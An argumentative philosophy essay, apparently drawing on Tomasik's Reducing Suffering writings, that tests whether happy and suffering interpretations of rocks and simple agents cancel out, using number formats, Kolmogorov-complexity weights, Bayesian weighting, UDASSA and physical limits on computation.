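On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives the test case of a simple learning agent, a program that receives a number as a reward or penalty after each action and adjusts what it does next. The agent takes action A three times and receives 0011, 0110 and 0111. It keeps taking action A and receives 1111, 1011 and 1000. From then on it avoids action A.

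The value of each number depends on how the program stores negative numbers. In two's complement, a very common format, the first of the four digits counts as -8 instead of 8, so 1011 is -8 + 2 + 1 = -5. The unsigned format has no negative numbers. In offset binary, we read the number as unsigned and then subtract 8.

| Format | First three numbers | Next three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two's complement | 3, 6, 7 | -1, -5, -8 |
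| Unsigned | 3, 6, 7 | 15, 11, 8 |
| Offset binary | -5, -2, -1 | 7, 3, 0 |

If the signals are read in two's complement, the agent kept taking action A while it brought rewards and stopped after a run of penalties. In the unsigned format, it stopped just after the rewards had become larger than ever. Tomasik accepts that this is possible, but it needs an extra assumption, perhaps that the agent gets tired of large rewards, which makes the interpretation more complex. Offset binary fits even worse, because the agent keeps taking the action while it brings penalties and gives it up when the penalties end. All three formats are easy to define, so the reason to favour two's complement is the agent's behaviour. Tomasik compares this to teleological theories of content, on which the meaning of a symbol depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

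Behaviour is a better guide to the sign of these numbers than to their size. In sign-and-magnitude format, the last three numbers are -7, -3 and 0, which add up to -10 instead of -14. An agent might well avoid action A in either case, but the cancellation proof needs the sizes to match exactly.

### Whether a new label makes a happy mind

Suppose we keep the two's complement interpretation but call the penalties pleasures. According to Williams (2026) in *Do bots feel bad?*, pleasant states typically motivate a creature to maintain, approach or repeat something, while unpleasant states typically motivate it to stop, avoid or withdraw. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) similarly defines valence as a computation that weights inputs and internal states for approach or avoidance, and reports such behaviour in amoebae, fish, insects and mammals.

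If a state is unpleasant because of its role in making the agent avoid actions, calling it pleasant doesn't change how it feels. The agent still avoids action A because of the penalties, so the new label misdescribes the same suffering mind. That mind's welfare is still negative, and counting the relabelled version as a second interpretation would add to the suffering instead of cancelling it.

Relabeling an unpleasant state as pleasant is more plausible under evaluativism, the view that an unpleasant state represents something as bad. If we can freely choose what a state represents, we can choose "good" instead. But Williams cites leading evaluativists among those who hold that valence motivates action by itself. It would be strange to call a state pleasure if it represented its cause as good but reliably drove the creature away from it.

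Williams also warns against identifying valence with motivation. In mammals, different brain networks handle liking and wanting, and a person with an addiction may badly want a drug but get little pleasure from it. So an agent's approaching something doesn't prove that the agent enjoys it. But this distinction does little to support cancellation. If a feeling could be reversed while every part of a mind's computation kept its role, the computation wouldn't settle whether the mind was happy, and V would have no definite value for that computation in Tomasik's formula.

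An experiment by Han and colleagues, which Williams discusses, shows how hard it is to infer a feeling from the role a state plays. They trained a small language model to navigate a maze whose tiles were emojis with no good or bad associations. One emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. After training, the model's internal activity for the two emojis lay in nearly opposite directions. Either direction could be labelled negative, but when the researchers pushed the activity in the penalty direction, the model backtracked and refused more often and reported less confidence in its answers, which suggests that the penalty direction is the bad one. Williams argues that such evidence still doesn't distinguish unpleasantness from, for example, a preference or a judgement about how the task is going.

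### Where neutral lies

We may also be unable to tell from behaviour which experiences are neutral. In an essay about simple parts of computer programs, also on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that we can often add the same amount to all of an agent's rewards without changing what it does. An agent that chooses a reward of 5 over 2 will also choose -5 over -8, so a negative reward doesn't show that the agent is in pain.

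Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, describe an exception for agents that can quit. Such an agent should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and it should immediately leave one that always pays between -1 and 0. Tomasik suggests a similar test for creatures that can talk: ask whether they would prefer to have no experience for a while. We can't ask most systems this, and he notes that even a person's answer leaves out any simpler processes in her brain that have no control over her speech.

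The position of neutral matters because the partner's welfare has to be exactly opposite to the original's, even if suffering and happiness count equally. Suppose we write an experience as the number r, but neutral is at z. Its welfare is then r - z. If we reverse the sign of r, the partner's welfare is -r - z, and the two add up to -2z. For example, if r is -5 and z is -2, the original has a welfare of -3 and the partner has a welfare of 7, which add up to 4. We could reverse the experience around z instead, but then the rule would have to specify z, which makes it longer.

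### Reversing the behaviour as well

If an agent is in a sealed box, we can reverse its behaviour along with its rewards by changing how we interpret it. Suppose Tomasik's agent has only two actions, A and B, and switches to B when it gives up A. Nothing outside the box determines what counts as repeating an action, so we can add two instructions to the rule of interpretation. One reverses the sign of every reward, and the other swaps the names of the two actions at every second step, so that switching counts as repeating and vice versa.

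| Step | Original action and reward | What the agent does next | Reinterpreted action and reward | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 3 | repeats | A, -3 | switches |
| 2 | A, 6 | repeats | B, -6 | switches |
| 3 | A, 7 | repeats | A, -7 | switches |
| 4 | A, -1 | repeats | B, 1 | switches |
| 5 | A, -5 | repeats | A, 5 | switches |
| 6 | A, -8 | switches | B, 8 | repeats |

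The original agent repeats its last action after every reward and reacts slowly to penalties, while the reinterpreted agent switches after every penalty and reacts slowly to rewards. The reinterpreted agent's rewards add up to -2 instead of 2, but it fits the roles of pleasure and displeasure exactly as well as the original does, so for a mind this simple it is a real counterpart rather than a false label.

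If we connect the box to a robot that rolls left for A and right for B, the second instruction means that left becomes right at every second step. We could reinterpret the robot's surroundings to match, but the rule would then have to cover everything the robot touches. Reversal therefore takes more bits to specify when a system has more contact with the world.

The happy interpretation also becomes harder to maintain as the mind becomes more complicated. Tomasik imagines Bob, who gets an electric shock. One could claim that Bob isn't suffering and just wanted to recoil, say "ouch", activate the pain regions of his brain and avoid shocks in future. Tomasik compares this to asking whether a wooden structure with legs, a flat top and a tablecloth, at which people eat, is really a table. A very simple agent is more like a waist-high boulder on a beach, which is a little like a table and a little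 like a chair. Adding a back support makes the boulder more like a chair, and each further effect of Bob's shock similarly makes it harder to interpret him as happy.

In a joke interpretation, the rule already generates the whole mind, so it can describe a happy woman from the start instead of converting a suffering one. If rocks contain suffering minds in this sense, they contain happy ones too. But the defender has to match each agony with a joy of the same size, and nothing guarantees that their descriptions will have the same length.

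Positive and negative interpretations needn't come in matching pairs. Tomasik considers a program that finds the shortest route between two points. Perhaps it is happy because it nearly always succeeds, or unhappy because it spends almost all its running time without having found the route. Its best guess keeps improving, which seems good, and it never stops changing things, which looks like restlessness. None of these interpretations is the exact opposite of another.

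### What a reversal costs in bits

Suppose the shortest program that interprets a rock as a particular mind in agony has K bits. Adding an instruction that reverses the valence gives a happy counterpart. If the instruction takes c bits, the shortest program for the counterpart has at most K + c bits. Reversing the counterpart restores the original, so the original's shortest program is at most c bits longer than the counterpart's. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c bits, and neither weight is more than 2^c times the other.

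This limit is too loose to guarantee much cancellation, since a counterpart that takes 10 extra bits has only 1/1024 of the original's weight. The two instructions for the sealed agent would probably take more than 10 bits, and a reversal for a brain could take even more. Williams notes that neuroscientists haven't settled whether pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale or two. If there are two, the rule has no single sign to reverse and has to exchange two mechanisms that may have different connections.

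The happy interpretation could also be the simpler one. If it were simpler in every pair, the rock would be happy on balance, which would be a reason to preserve it rather than ignore it. If it were simpler in only some pairs, the differences might still not cancel out. Suppose the simpler interpretation in each pair has weight 2w and the other has weight w. In one pair, the values are -100 and 100 and the suffering interpretation is simpler, so the pair contributes -200w + 100w = -100w. In nine other pairs, the values are -10 and 10 and the happy interpretation is simpler, so each contributes 20w - 10w = 10w. The total is -100w + 90w = -10w, even though the happy interpretation is simpler in nine of the ten pairs.

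Armstrong and Mindermann describe two opposite accounts of a person that are both about as simple as possible. In one, she always wants to do exactly what she does, so she is always satisfied. In the other, she always wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, so she fails every time. In a third, about equally simple, she wants nothing and just acts as she does. They argue that any account we would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify her particular biases. If simplicity alone set the weights, these three accounts would count for more than the reasonable one, and what she actually wants would hardly matter. The accounts concern wants, not feelings, but a rule that balanced happiness against suffering in this way would do so for people as well as rocks.

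### Choosing a language that makes the weights equal

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we could invent a language in which the program for our favourite account is just "0" and every other account needs an extremely long one. The fixed number of bits needed to translate between two languages can be as large as we like. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable, and until someone chooses one, we can't say whether the happy or the suffering interpretation of a rock is simpler.

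Alexander and Hutter show how to choose a language that makes opposites exactly equal. They wanted to measure an agent's intelligence by the rewards it would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

score = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of its shortest program, and V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, between -1 and 1. Each environment has a dual, identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. If an agent presses the same button whatever happens and earns 0.4 in some environment by luck, it loses 0.4 in the dual. If the two environments' shortest programs differ in length, their weights differ too, so the rewards don't cancel to give the zero score one would expect for such an agent.

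They solve this by requiring every program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program normally, and NEG runs it with the signs of the rewards reversed. An environment and its dual then always have shortest programs of the same length, and any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero. We could do the same for interpretations of a rock by starting each rule with "as written" or "reversed".

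Alexander and Hutter defend the requirement of symmetry by imagining a world in which programmers write punishments as positive numbers. That convention would be as good as ours, so a language shouldn't favour either. This is a reasonable argument about notation, but it doesn't show that the rock's happy and suffering interpretations already have equal weight. They also point out that, without the requirement, we can choose a language in which a very short program describes an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1, so that every agent scores above zero. Similarly, a language with a very short program for a blissful mind could make every rock count as happy.

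The keyword would also reverse the pain of the man with the kidney stone just as easily. The defender can reply that it changes only the labels. In Alexander and Hutter's mathematics, if we reverse the rewards in both the environment and the agent, the agent takes the same actions and its total reward has the opposite sign. But this agent behaves as the original would if it mistook punishments for rewards, so on the role-based account of valence it isn't a happy counterpart. If that is right, the keyword doesn't reverse the man's pain, but it also can't supply real counterparts for the minds in the rock. A second keyword that reversed behaviour as well could supply them, but then it could reverse the man's pain too.

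### Weights that depend on what a system does

A better way to distinguish the rock from the man is to let the weights depend on how well an interpretation fits the system's effects. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does this for preferences. He works with cellular automata, which are model worlds made of cells that change according to fixed rules. Any finite collection of cells counts as a structure, and he asks how strongly each structure prefers each possible outcome. His answer uses Bayes' theorem:

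P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a structure and u is a utility function, which scores every possible history of the world. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(s | u) is the probability that someone who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put s there. The result, P(u | s), is the weight of u in the structure's welfare.

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. Let u be the time the room spends at 20 degrees, and let -u be its opposite. The two are about equally simple. But if someone who wanted a steady 20 degrees would install this thermostat with probability 1 in 100, and someone who wanted to avoid 20 degrees would install it with probability 1 in 100,000, then u gets a thousand times the weight of -u, and almost nothing cancels. If the object were instead a rock that neither person had any reason to choose, u and -u would get about the same weight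 and their contributions would cancel.

This is close to what the defender wants, because opposites cancel in objects that do nothing in particular and don't cancel in people. But the opposing weights are unlikely to match exactly. A rock stores heat during the day and releases it at night, so it suits someone who wants a steady temperature slightly better than someone who wants the opposite. Every rock has many small effects like this, and each one makes the weights in some pair unequal. Oesterheld himself worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the sum.

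### Exact and random cancellation

Perhaps happy and suffering processes are not paired, but their numbers are roughly equal by chance, like heads and tails in repeated coin flips. Suppose each of N independent processes is worth +1 or -1 with equal probability. The expected total is zero. Each value has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent values add, so the total has a variance of N and a typical size of √N.

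| Number of processes | Typical remainder | Remainder as a share of all welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^80 | 10^40 | 1 in 10^40 |

With one process for each of the roughly 10^80 hydrogen atoms in the observable universe, almost everything cancels, but around 10^40 units remain. If each unit is worth 10^-30 of a human, the remainder equals 10^10 humans, or roughly everyone on Earth. The probability of a remainder of exactly zero is about 8 in 10^41.

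However, random signs do make faint sentience much less worrying. To match humanity, each atom would need 10^-30 of a human's sentience, rather than the 10^-70 that is enough when all the signs agree. At 10^-70 per atom, the amount typically left after cancellation would be equivalent to 10^-30 of one human, which is negligible.

The calculation depends on the signs being independent, and in physics they probably aren't. Every electron repels every other electron by the same law. If one repulsion is slightly unpleasant, they presumably all are, so they don't cancel. Even a slight shared tendency matters. If the probability of suffering exceeds the probability of happiness by ε, the expected total over N processes is -εN. With 10^80 processes, this is larger than the random remainder whenever ε is greater than 10^-40.

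Random cancellation is also much weaker among the interpretations of a single rock, because their weights are so unequal. Suppose all the values are +1 or -1 and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with the simplest interpretation weighted most. The first weight is larger than the next thousand combined, which add up to slightly less than 1/2. Whether the rock is happy or suffering then depends on the simplest interpretation, however many others have random signs. Counting every collection of atoms as a separate system would add far more terms, but collections that share most of their atoms aren't independent either.

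### When the total depends on the order

We have assumed so far that there is a total, but the sum can depend on the order in which we add the terms. The pairs +1 and -1, +1/2 and -1/2, +1/3 and -1/3 and so on came to zero in one order and about 0.69 in another, and they can also come to -3. We start with the negative terms from -1 to -1/11, which add up to about -3.02. Adding the first positive term, +1, brings the sum to about -2.02. The negative terms from -1/12 to -1/31 take it just below -3 again, and then we add +1/2. Continuing this way uses every term exactly once, and because the terms keep shrinking toward zero, the sum settles at -3. Oesterheld, whose own formula faces this problem, cites the Riemann series theorem, which implies that we could have reached any other total.

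Expected welfare would converge if there were a limit on how good or bad a computation can be. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only when the function is bounded, and always converge when it is.

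The proof relies on how large a number a short program can produce. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs produces. For any function a computer can calculate, B(x) is larger at infinitely many values of x. De Blanc assumes that the probabilities of the hypotheses stay above some positive function that a computer can calculate, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset B's growth. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility whose size is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1 or at most -1 to the expected utility sum, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

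The theorem is about hypotheses, but the same reasoning applies to interpretations if we replace probabilities with weights and utilities with the values of minds. Suppose a program describes one mind in agony, and adding 100 bits makes it describe 10^(10^10) copies. The extra bits divide the program's weight by about 10^30, but if each copy counts separately, they multiply the suffering by 10^(10^10), so the longer program contributes far more to the total. The same is true of a mind in bliss. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that keeps interacting with its environment, and finds that if utility has no upper or lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

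A defender's only reason to add each suffering interpretation to its happy counterpart first would be that this order gives zero. De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be to use a bounded utility function. For minds in matter, this would mean that beyond some point, doubling the number of people in agony hardly makes things worse, which is difficult to accept. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses, which looks more promising here. Tomasik notes that the usual definition of implementation requires a separate physical state for every computational state. If we also require a separate part of the rock for every part of the computation's memory, as Chalmers does, a rock of a given size can't implement 10^(10^10) minds, and its total welfare is finite.

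The sum over all the matter in an infinite universe could still diverge. Oesterheld's remedy resembles comparing running totals for the dentist's patients. For each moment, place and utility function, we subtract the weighted welfare in one possible history from that in another, then add up the differences. The order of addition can matter here too. If no comparison works, he says we may call the two histories incomparable or about equally good.

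## Does the welfare of matter depend on what people do with it?

Blasting a rock might not change the welfare in it, even if that welfare isn't zero. To show this, a defender of invariance has to work out how rearranging matter affects the weights on its interpretations. No one seems to have published this calculation, but most of it follows from Tomasik's suggestion that an interpretation's weight should be proportional to 2^-K, where K is the number of bits needed to specify it.

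### What a rule gains from reading the rock

Suppose that m is the complete history of Alice's mind over one day, and p is a complete description of a cliff. Let K(m) be the Kolmogorov complexity of m. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines the conditional complexity K(m|p) as the length of the shortest program that produces m when given p as input. This is the length of the simplest rule for deriving the history of Alice's mind from the description of the cliff.

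If K(m) is a million bits, K(m|p) can't be much more than a million, because the program can ignore the cliff and produce Alice's day by itself. It can be much less only if the cliff contains something that helps describe her day. If neither the cliff nor the rubble helps, K(m|p) is about equal to K(m) both before and after the blast, so Alice's weight stays at about 2^-1,000,000.

Some rocks might shorten the rule by luck, but few can shorten it much. Suppose a machine flips coins to create a random rock, flips more coins to write a random rule, and then applies the rule to the rock. Its chance of producing Alice's day is the average weight she gets in rocks of that kind. By a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, no computable process of this sort can produce m with a probability greater than a constant times 2^-K(m). So on average, random rocks can't raise her weight by more than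 a constant factor. It also follows that at most about one rock in 2^k shortens the rule by k bits, which for 20 bits is about one in a million.

This supports the claim that J, the welfare under joke interpretations, is fixed, but it doesn't show that J is zero. If Alice's day is worth -100, it adds about -100 × 2^-1,000,000 to the welfare of every rock, whether or not anybody blasts the rock.

### How nearly fixed the weights are

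A rule that ignores the cliff is just as long when we apply it to the rubble, so its weight before any scaling doesn't change. The weight of a rule that makes some use of the cliff can change. Suppose a mind spends the day watching static on a screen, and the static happens to match the positions of the cliff's atoms. A rule can copy this static from the cliff instead of listing it, which saves many bits. After the blast, that mind loses weight and another mind, whose static matches the rubble, gains some. If the exact pattern of the static doesn't affect how either mind feels, the total stays about the same.

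Tomasik also scales each system's weights to add up to 1, and the amount of scaling may differ between the cliff and the rubble. The difference is limited because some very short rules fit every system. If the rule that divides a system's history at noon takes 20 bits, the scaling factors can differ by a factor of at most 2^20, or about a million. The actual difference should be far smaller, since the same short rules make up most of the sum in both cases.

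However, even a small difference could matter if happiness and suffering nearly cancel. Suppose the happy minds in the cliff contribute +1,000 and the suffering ones -1,001, for a total of -1. If the blast raises the weight of every suffering mind by 1%, the total falls to about -11. The rubble is then about eleven times as bad as the cliff, though no weight has changed by more than 1%. The calculation shows that each weight is roughly fixed, but the defender needs the total to be roughly fixed too.

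### When one computer outweighs every atom

Suppose a computer simulates Alice's day, and a 10,000-bit rule is enough to specify which parts of its memory to read and how. That is 990,000 fewer bits than the cliff requires. Before scaling, her weight in the computer is therefore 2^990,000 (about 10^298,020) times her weight in the cliff.

Ordinary matter might make up for this by its quantity. The writer Paul Almond, whom Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering, suggests that any algorithm could be found in a single electron under a sufficiently complex interpretation. Tomasik isn't sure he accepts this, because a computation normally needs a different physical state for each of its states. But if we accept it to give ordinary matter its best case, each of the universe's roughly 10^80 atoms has a reading on which it runs Alice's day. Since 10^80 is about 2^266, the computer outweighs all the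 atoms combined, counting one such reading for each, if it saves more than 266 bits. A message of about 33 characters is that long.

| Bits the computer saves | Alice's weight in the computer, relative to all the atoms together |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-50 |
| 266 | about equal |
| 300 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 10^221 |

Even a short simulation is likely to save this much. In the comments under *Taking Occam Seriously*, a 2009 forum post by steven0461, SilasBarta argued that anyone who interprets random motion as a program has to keep expanding the interpretation as time passes, which isn't necessary for a computer. This is true of outside input that Alice's program can't predict, though a rule that contains her whole program can run it for as long as we like without being expanded. If a camera sends her 1,000 unpredictable bits a second, a rule for the cliff has to list them all, whereas a rule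 for the computer can read them from memory. The computer then saves more than 266 bits within 0.27 seconds.

So total welfare isn't fixed once we include strong implementations. Starting or stopping a single simulation can change the welfare of human-like minds by more than all the far-fetched readings of atoms as minds contribute, and changing what happens in a brain should have the same effect.

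Suppose the computer also saves a detailed log of Alice's day. A short rule can extract her day from the log, so if these weights depended only on simplicity, copying a log of her agony would be as bad as running the simulation again. Requiring a separate physical state for each moment of her day would exclude a log that sits unchanged on a disk, but not one that scrolls across a screen. To give the screen a low weight, Tomasik would have to use his other criteria, such as whether the system would have behaved differently if Alice had seen something else, since the screen would have shown the same day regardless.

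### Counting the systems

If every system contributes the same amount to J, then J is fixed only if the number of systems is fixed. Suppose the cliff has n atoms and the blast breaks it into 1,000 pieces.

| What counts as a system | Systems before the blast | Systems after the blast |
|---|---|---|
| A connected object | 1 | 1,000 |
| A single atom | n | n |
| Any collection of atoms | 2^n - 1 | 2^n - 1 |

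If only connected objects count, crushing rock into gravel multiplies the welfare of the human-like minds in it. If those minds are suffering on balance, crushing a cliff to make a gravel road would be a moral disaster.

Tomasik lets any part of the universe count as a system, as in the last row. The number of collections then depends only on how many atoms there are and not on where they are, which seems to help the defender, but it also makes the total welfare extremely sensitive to the number of atoms. An experimental fusion reactor turns two hydrogen atoms into one helium atom and a loose neutron. Having one atom fewer halves the number of collections of atoms, so a single reaction would remove half of all the welfare under joke interpretations in the universe. If we counted loose neutrons as well, the reaction would change nothing. It's hard to believe that so much welfare depends on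 whether we count loose neutrons.

The comparison with the computer still holds after this change in the counting. A random collection of the universe's atoms includes about half of the computer's atoms, which is usually enough to read its memory because ordinary computers have a lot of redundancy. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) mentions that each logic gate moves millions of electrons. So we can find Alice's day in almost every collection, but the rule now also has to specify where the computer is. Singling out one atom among 10^80 takes about 266 bits, so the computer still has to save about 266 bits to outweigh the joke interpretations. The number of collections multiplies both sides equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

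The total amount of welfare is harder to remove from the calculation. To avoid the results about gravel and fusion, a defender of invariance needs a rule for dividing weight among overlapping systems, which Tomasik's formula lacks.

### The simplest computations get most of the weight

Even in the computer that runs Alice's simulation, most of the weight goes to computations other than Alice's. If the rule for dividing the computer's history at noon takes 20 bits and the rule for finding Alice takes 10,000, the two-state machine gets 2^9,980 (about 10^3,004) times her weight. It then contributes more than she does unless its value is less than about 10^-3,004 of hers. The computer also runs many other simple computations.

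The noon rule fits the cliff, the rubble and the computer equally well, so its contribution doesn't depend on what people do. But the contribution of other simple computations does. Tomasik considers a very crude kind of reinforcement, in which a system that does something keeps doing it, and more strongly. A falling ball fits this description because it speeds up as it falls. A ball that has hit the ground fits it only if we define its behaviour as "falling before five seconds, or lying on the ground after five seconds", which takes more bits to specify.

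If the kind of reinforcement found in falling water involves some faint welfare, a dam changes the total, because it changes how much water falls and how far. If repulsion is slightly unpleasant for electrons, people can also change the total by changing how close together electrons are. The claim that welfare stays fixed whatever people do is therefore most plausible for human-like minds in rocks, which have almost none of the weight, and least plausible for simple physical processes, which may have nearly all of it.

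Tomasik also considers setting the weights with Bayes' theorem, as Oesterheld does for preferences. We pretend that some computation c, under interpretation i, generated the physical system p, and ask how likely that is:

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i)

The last factor is larger for simpler computations and interpretations, and the factor before it is larger if they predict the system's physical states accurately. A rule that finds Alice in the cliff predicts nothing about where the cliff's atoms are, so her weight falls even further. The noon rule also predicts poorly. But Tomasik points out that if we observe a system for long enough, the best interpretation may be the laws of physics. Both the cliff and a brain would then implement their own physics and hardly anything else. This defeats the purpose, which was to find higher-level processes such as thoughts and feelings.

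### Almond's measure

Almond reached similar weights by considering all the programs that could search a physical system for a mind, which he calls "algorithm detectors". In the discussion under steven0461's post, he proposed that a mind exists with less *measure* if it is harder to find, because a smaller proportion of all possible detectors would find it. If we write detectors by flipping a coin for each bit, a given K-bit detector has probability 2^-K, so short detectors account for most of a mind's measure, as in Tomasik's formula. Almost all the detectors that find Alice in the cliff would also find her in the rubble, because they contain her whole history and would produce it from anything.

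SilasBarta thought such detectors shouldn't count. He proposed that a physical process implements an algorithm, at least partly, if we can learn something about the algorithm's result from the result of the process. We learn nothing about Alice from the cliff, so on this view it doesn't contain her at all.

Almond replied with the case of a simulated mind that gradually encrypts itself, becoming slightly harder to find with each step. He thought it would be arbitrary to say that the mind stops existing when the detector becomes as long as the mind's own program. He also imagined two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue ball. He argued that as the blue-ball simulation becomes harder to find, you should gradually consider it less likely that you will see blue, without suddenly ruling it out at any point.

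But SilasBarta doesn't need a sudden cut-off. We can take the weight 2^-K(m|p) and subtract 2^-K(m), the weight Alice would get from a rule that ignored the system. She then gets zero if the system saves no bits, meaning that nothing in it helps to find her. If it saves one bit, she keeps half of her original weight, and if it saves ten, she keeps 99.9%. Her weight therefore fades gradually as she encrypts herself, as Almond wanted.

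The subtraction also shows that the disagreement between Almond and SilasBarta matters little to the council's decision. Almond would say that the rock contains a fixed amount of human-like welfare, and SilasBarta would say that it contains none. But the subtraction removes the same amount from every system, so if the number of systems stays the same, it doesn't change the difference in welfare between building the dam and not building it. Both would therefore give the council the same advice.

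Encryption raises another problem for measuring difficulty in bits. Suppose someone encrypts Alice's simulation with a 256-bit key. A short program can try every possible key until one turns the data into something orderly. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the encryption adds far fewer than 256 bits and hardly reduces her weight. If the key is random and as long as the data, trying every key produces every possible message. The data alone then contains no information about her, so her weight in it is no greater than in the cliff. Anyone who thinks the first kind of encryption should matter has to limit how long a rule may run.

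Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, recommend such a limit for a different reason. They show that many systems nobody designed as computers, such as cells and insect colonies, can be read as performing infinitely many different computations. They point out that people usually assume, tacitly, that the decoding rule isn't itself doing the computation. To enforce this, they suggest restricting the time or memory allowed for decoding. For example, we could require the decoding time to grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly answers the claim that a waterfall plays chess by requiring an efficient translation of chess problems into problems about the waterfall.

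Restricting how fast decoding time grows doesn't exclude any rule that finishes decoding Alice's day, because the restriction applies to whole families of problems and her day is a single finite case. We need a fixed limit on the number of steps instead. Using the earlier figures of 10^15 steps to read a simulated day from memory and 10^20 to compute it from scratch, a limit of 10^16 would include the computer and exclude the rock. Alice's contribution to J would then be zero both before and after the blast, but we would have to justify choosing 10^16.

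### Weighting observers by their simplicity

Wei Dai used weights of this kind to work out what an observer should expect to experience. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, he proposed the theory on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. UDASSA stands for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution gives each string of bits the probability that a computer running a random program would output it, which is roughly 2^-K. According to *Summary of UDASSA*, you should then think of your present moment of experience as randomly selected from all such moments, with higher-weighted ones more likely.

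*Summary of UDASSA* suggests that what people do can affect the weight of Alice's experience, even though UDASSA starts only from programs, whereas Tomasik's formula starts from a physical system. If her weight were a mathematical constant that nobody could affect, invariance would be true of everybody, including people in ordinary pain. Most of the weight of observers like us probably comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and another that picks out an observer in it. If people in that universe copy Alice, a program can find her in two places instead of one, and her weight roughly doubles. Their decision to copy her is one of the things the program computes. Her weight is fixed only in the way that any program's output is fixed, and people's decisions help determine that output.

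Tomasik makes a related point with a betting example. Three simulations of the same person run in identical conditions, except that one is in a blue room and two are in a red room. She has to bet on the colour of her room. If she cares about the simulations, she should bet on red, because two of the three will win. If she cared just as much about joke copies of herself in the walls, her choice would hardly matter, since we could always interpret some piece of wall as a copy that wins. But nearly all the wall copies stop matching her at the next step unless we invent new rules for interpreting the wall, so Tomasik gives them extremely low weight.

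Two-part programs also affect the comparison between the computer and the atoms. A rule that doesn't use the cliff could generate the whole universe from its laws and then locate Alice in it. This might take far fewer than a million bits, in which case the computer would save far fewer than 990,000. But the rule must include the laws of physics and specify where in the universe to look, which takes about 266 bits if it must single out one atom among 10^80. We need neither when we start with a description of the computer, so the computer should still save more than 266 bits, unless Alice is somewhere unusually easy to specify.

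That exception leads to odd results if we use UDASSA's weights to decide how much an observer's welfare matters. If moving Alice to a place that was easier to describe saved ten bits, her pain would count about a thousand times as much. A simulation of Alice would count twice as much on a computer two atoms thick as on one a single atom thick, because a program could find her in either layer. People could therefore change the total in ways that seem unrelated to how anyone feels. Dai later gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, which evaluates choices directly instead of asking which observer one is likely to be.

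### Whether physical limits could fix the total

A defender of invariance could give up these weights and look for a physical quantity that stays the same whatever people build. Energy by itself has little to do with minds, but it limits how fast anything can compute. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates that a system with average energy E can perform at most

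2E/πħ

logical operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc^2, or about 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The formula doesn't mention how the matter is arranged. A one-kilogram rock has the same limit as a one-kilogram laptop.

If welfare depended only on this limit, blasting the cliff or building the dam would leave it unchanged, because neither would destroy any energy. But the limit is the fastest that matter could compute, and matter can compute far more slowly. A laptop that performs 10^12 operations per second uses about one part in 5 × 10^38 of its capacity. It would be strange if a person's welfare depended on how fast her atoms could have computed.

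The defender could reply that both the rock and the laptop are always computing, if we count everything their particles do. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* describes an interpretation on which every particle registers one or more bits and performs operations whenever it interacts with another. He estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. On this interpretation, turning the rock into a laptop would change what its operations compute, but wouldn't necessarily increase their number. As with forms of energy, total welfare would stay fixed only if every operation had the same value, whether it was in a brain in agony or a brain at ease, and someone who believed that would have no reason to relieve pain.

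It is also doubtful that energy alone limits how fast a system can compute. Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) describes quantum systems whose computing speed, relative to their energy, grows without limit as the number of steps increases. He concludes that a speed limit needs further assumptions, such as assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast information can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) also reports his objection. If he is right, two systems with the same energy could have different maximum speeds.

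Arrangement matters even more if we count only the energy that drives a computation and leave out the rest of mc^2. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* counts energy this way for quantum computers and finds that they reach the limit set by the energy of the interactions that operate their gates. Photosynthesis can also reach the limit when a leaf absorbs light and passes the energy along. If welfare depended on how much computing happened at the limit, planting trees on the cliff would change the total.

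Landauer's principle gives a different result, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit depends on temperature. The table shows what each limit implies for one kilogram of matter if people could use all its energy for computation.

| Possible measure of welfare | At 300 kelvin | At 3 kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum operations per second (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Total bits it could erase (Landauer) | 3 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^39 |

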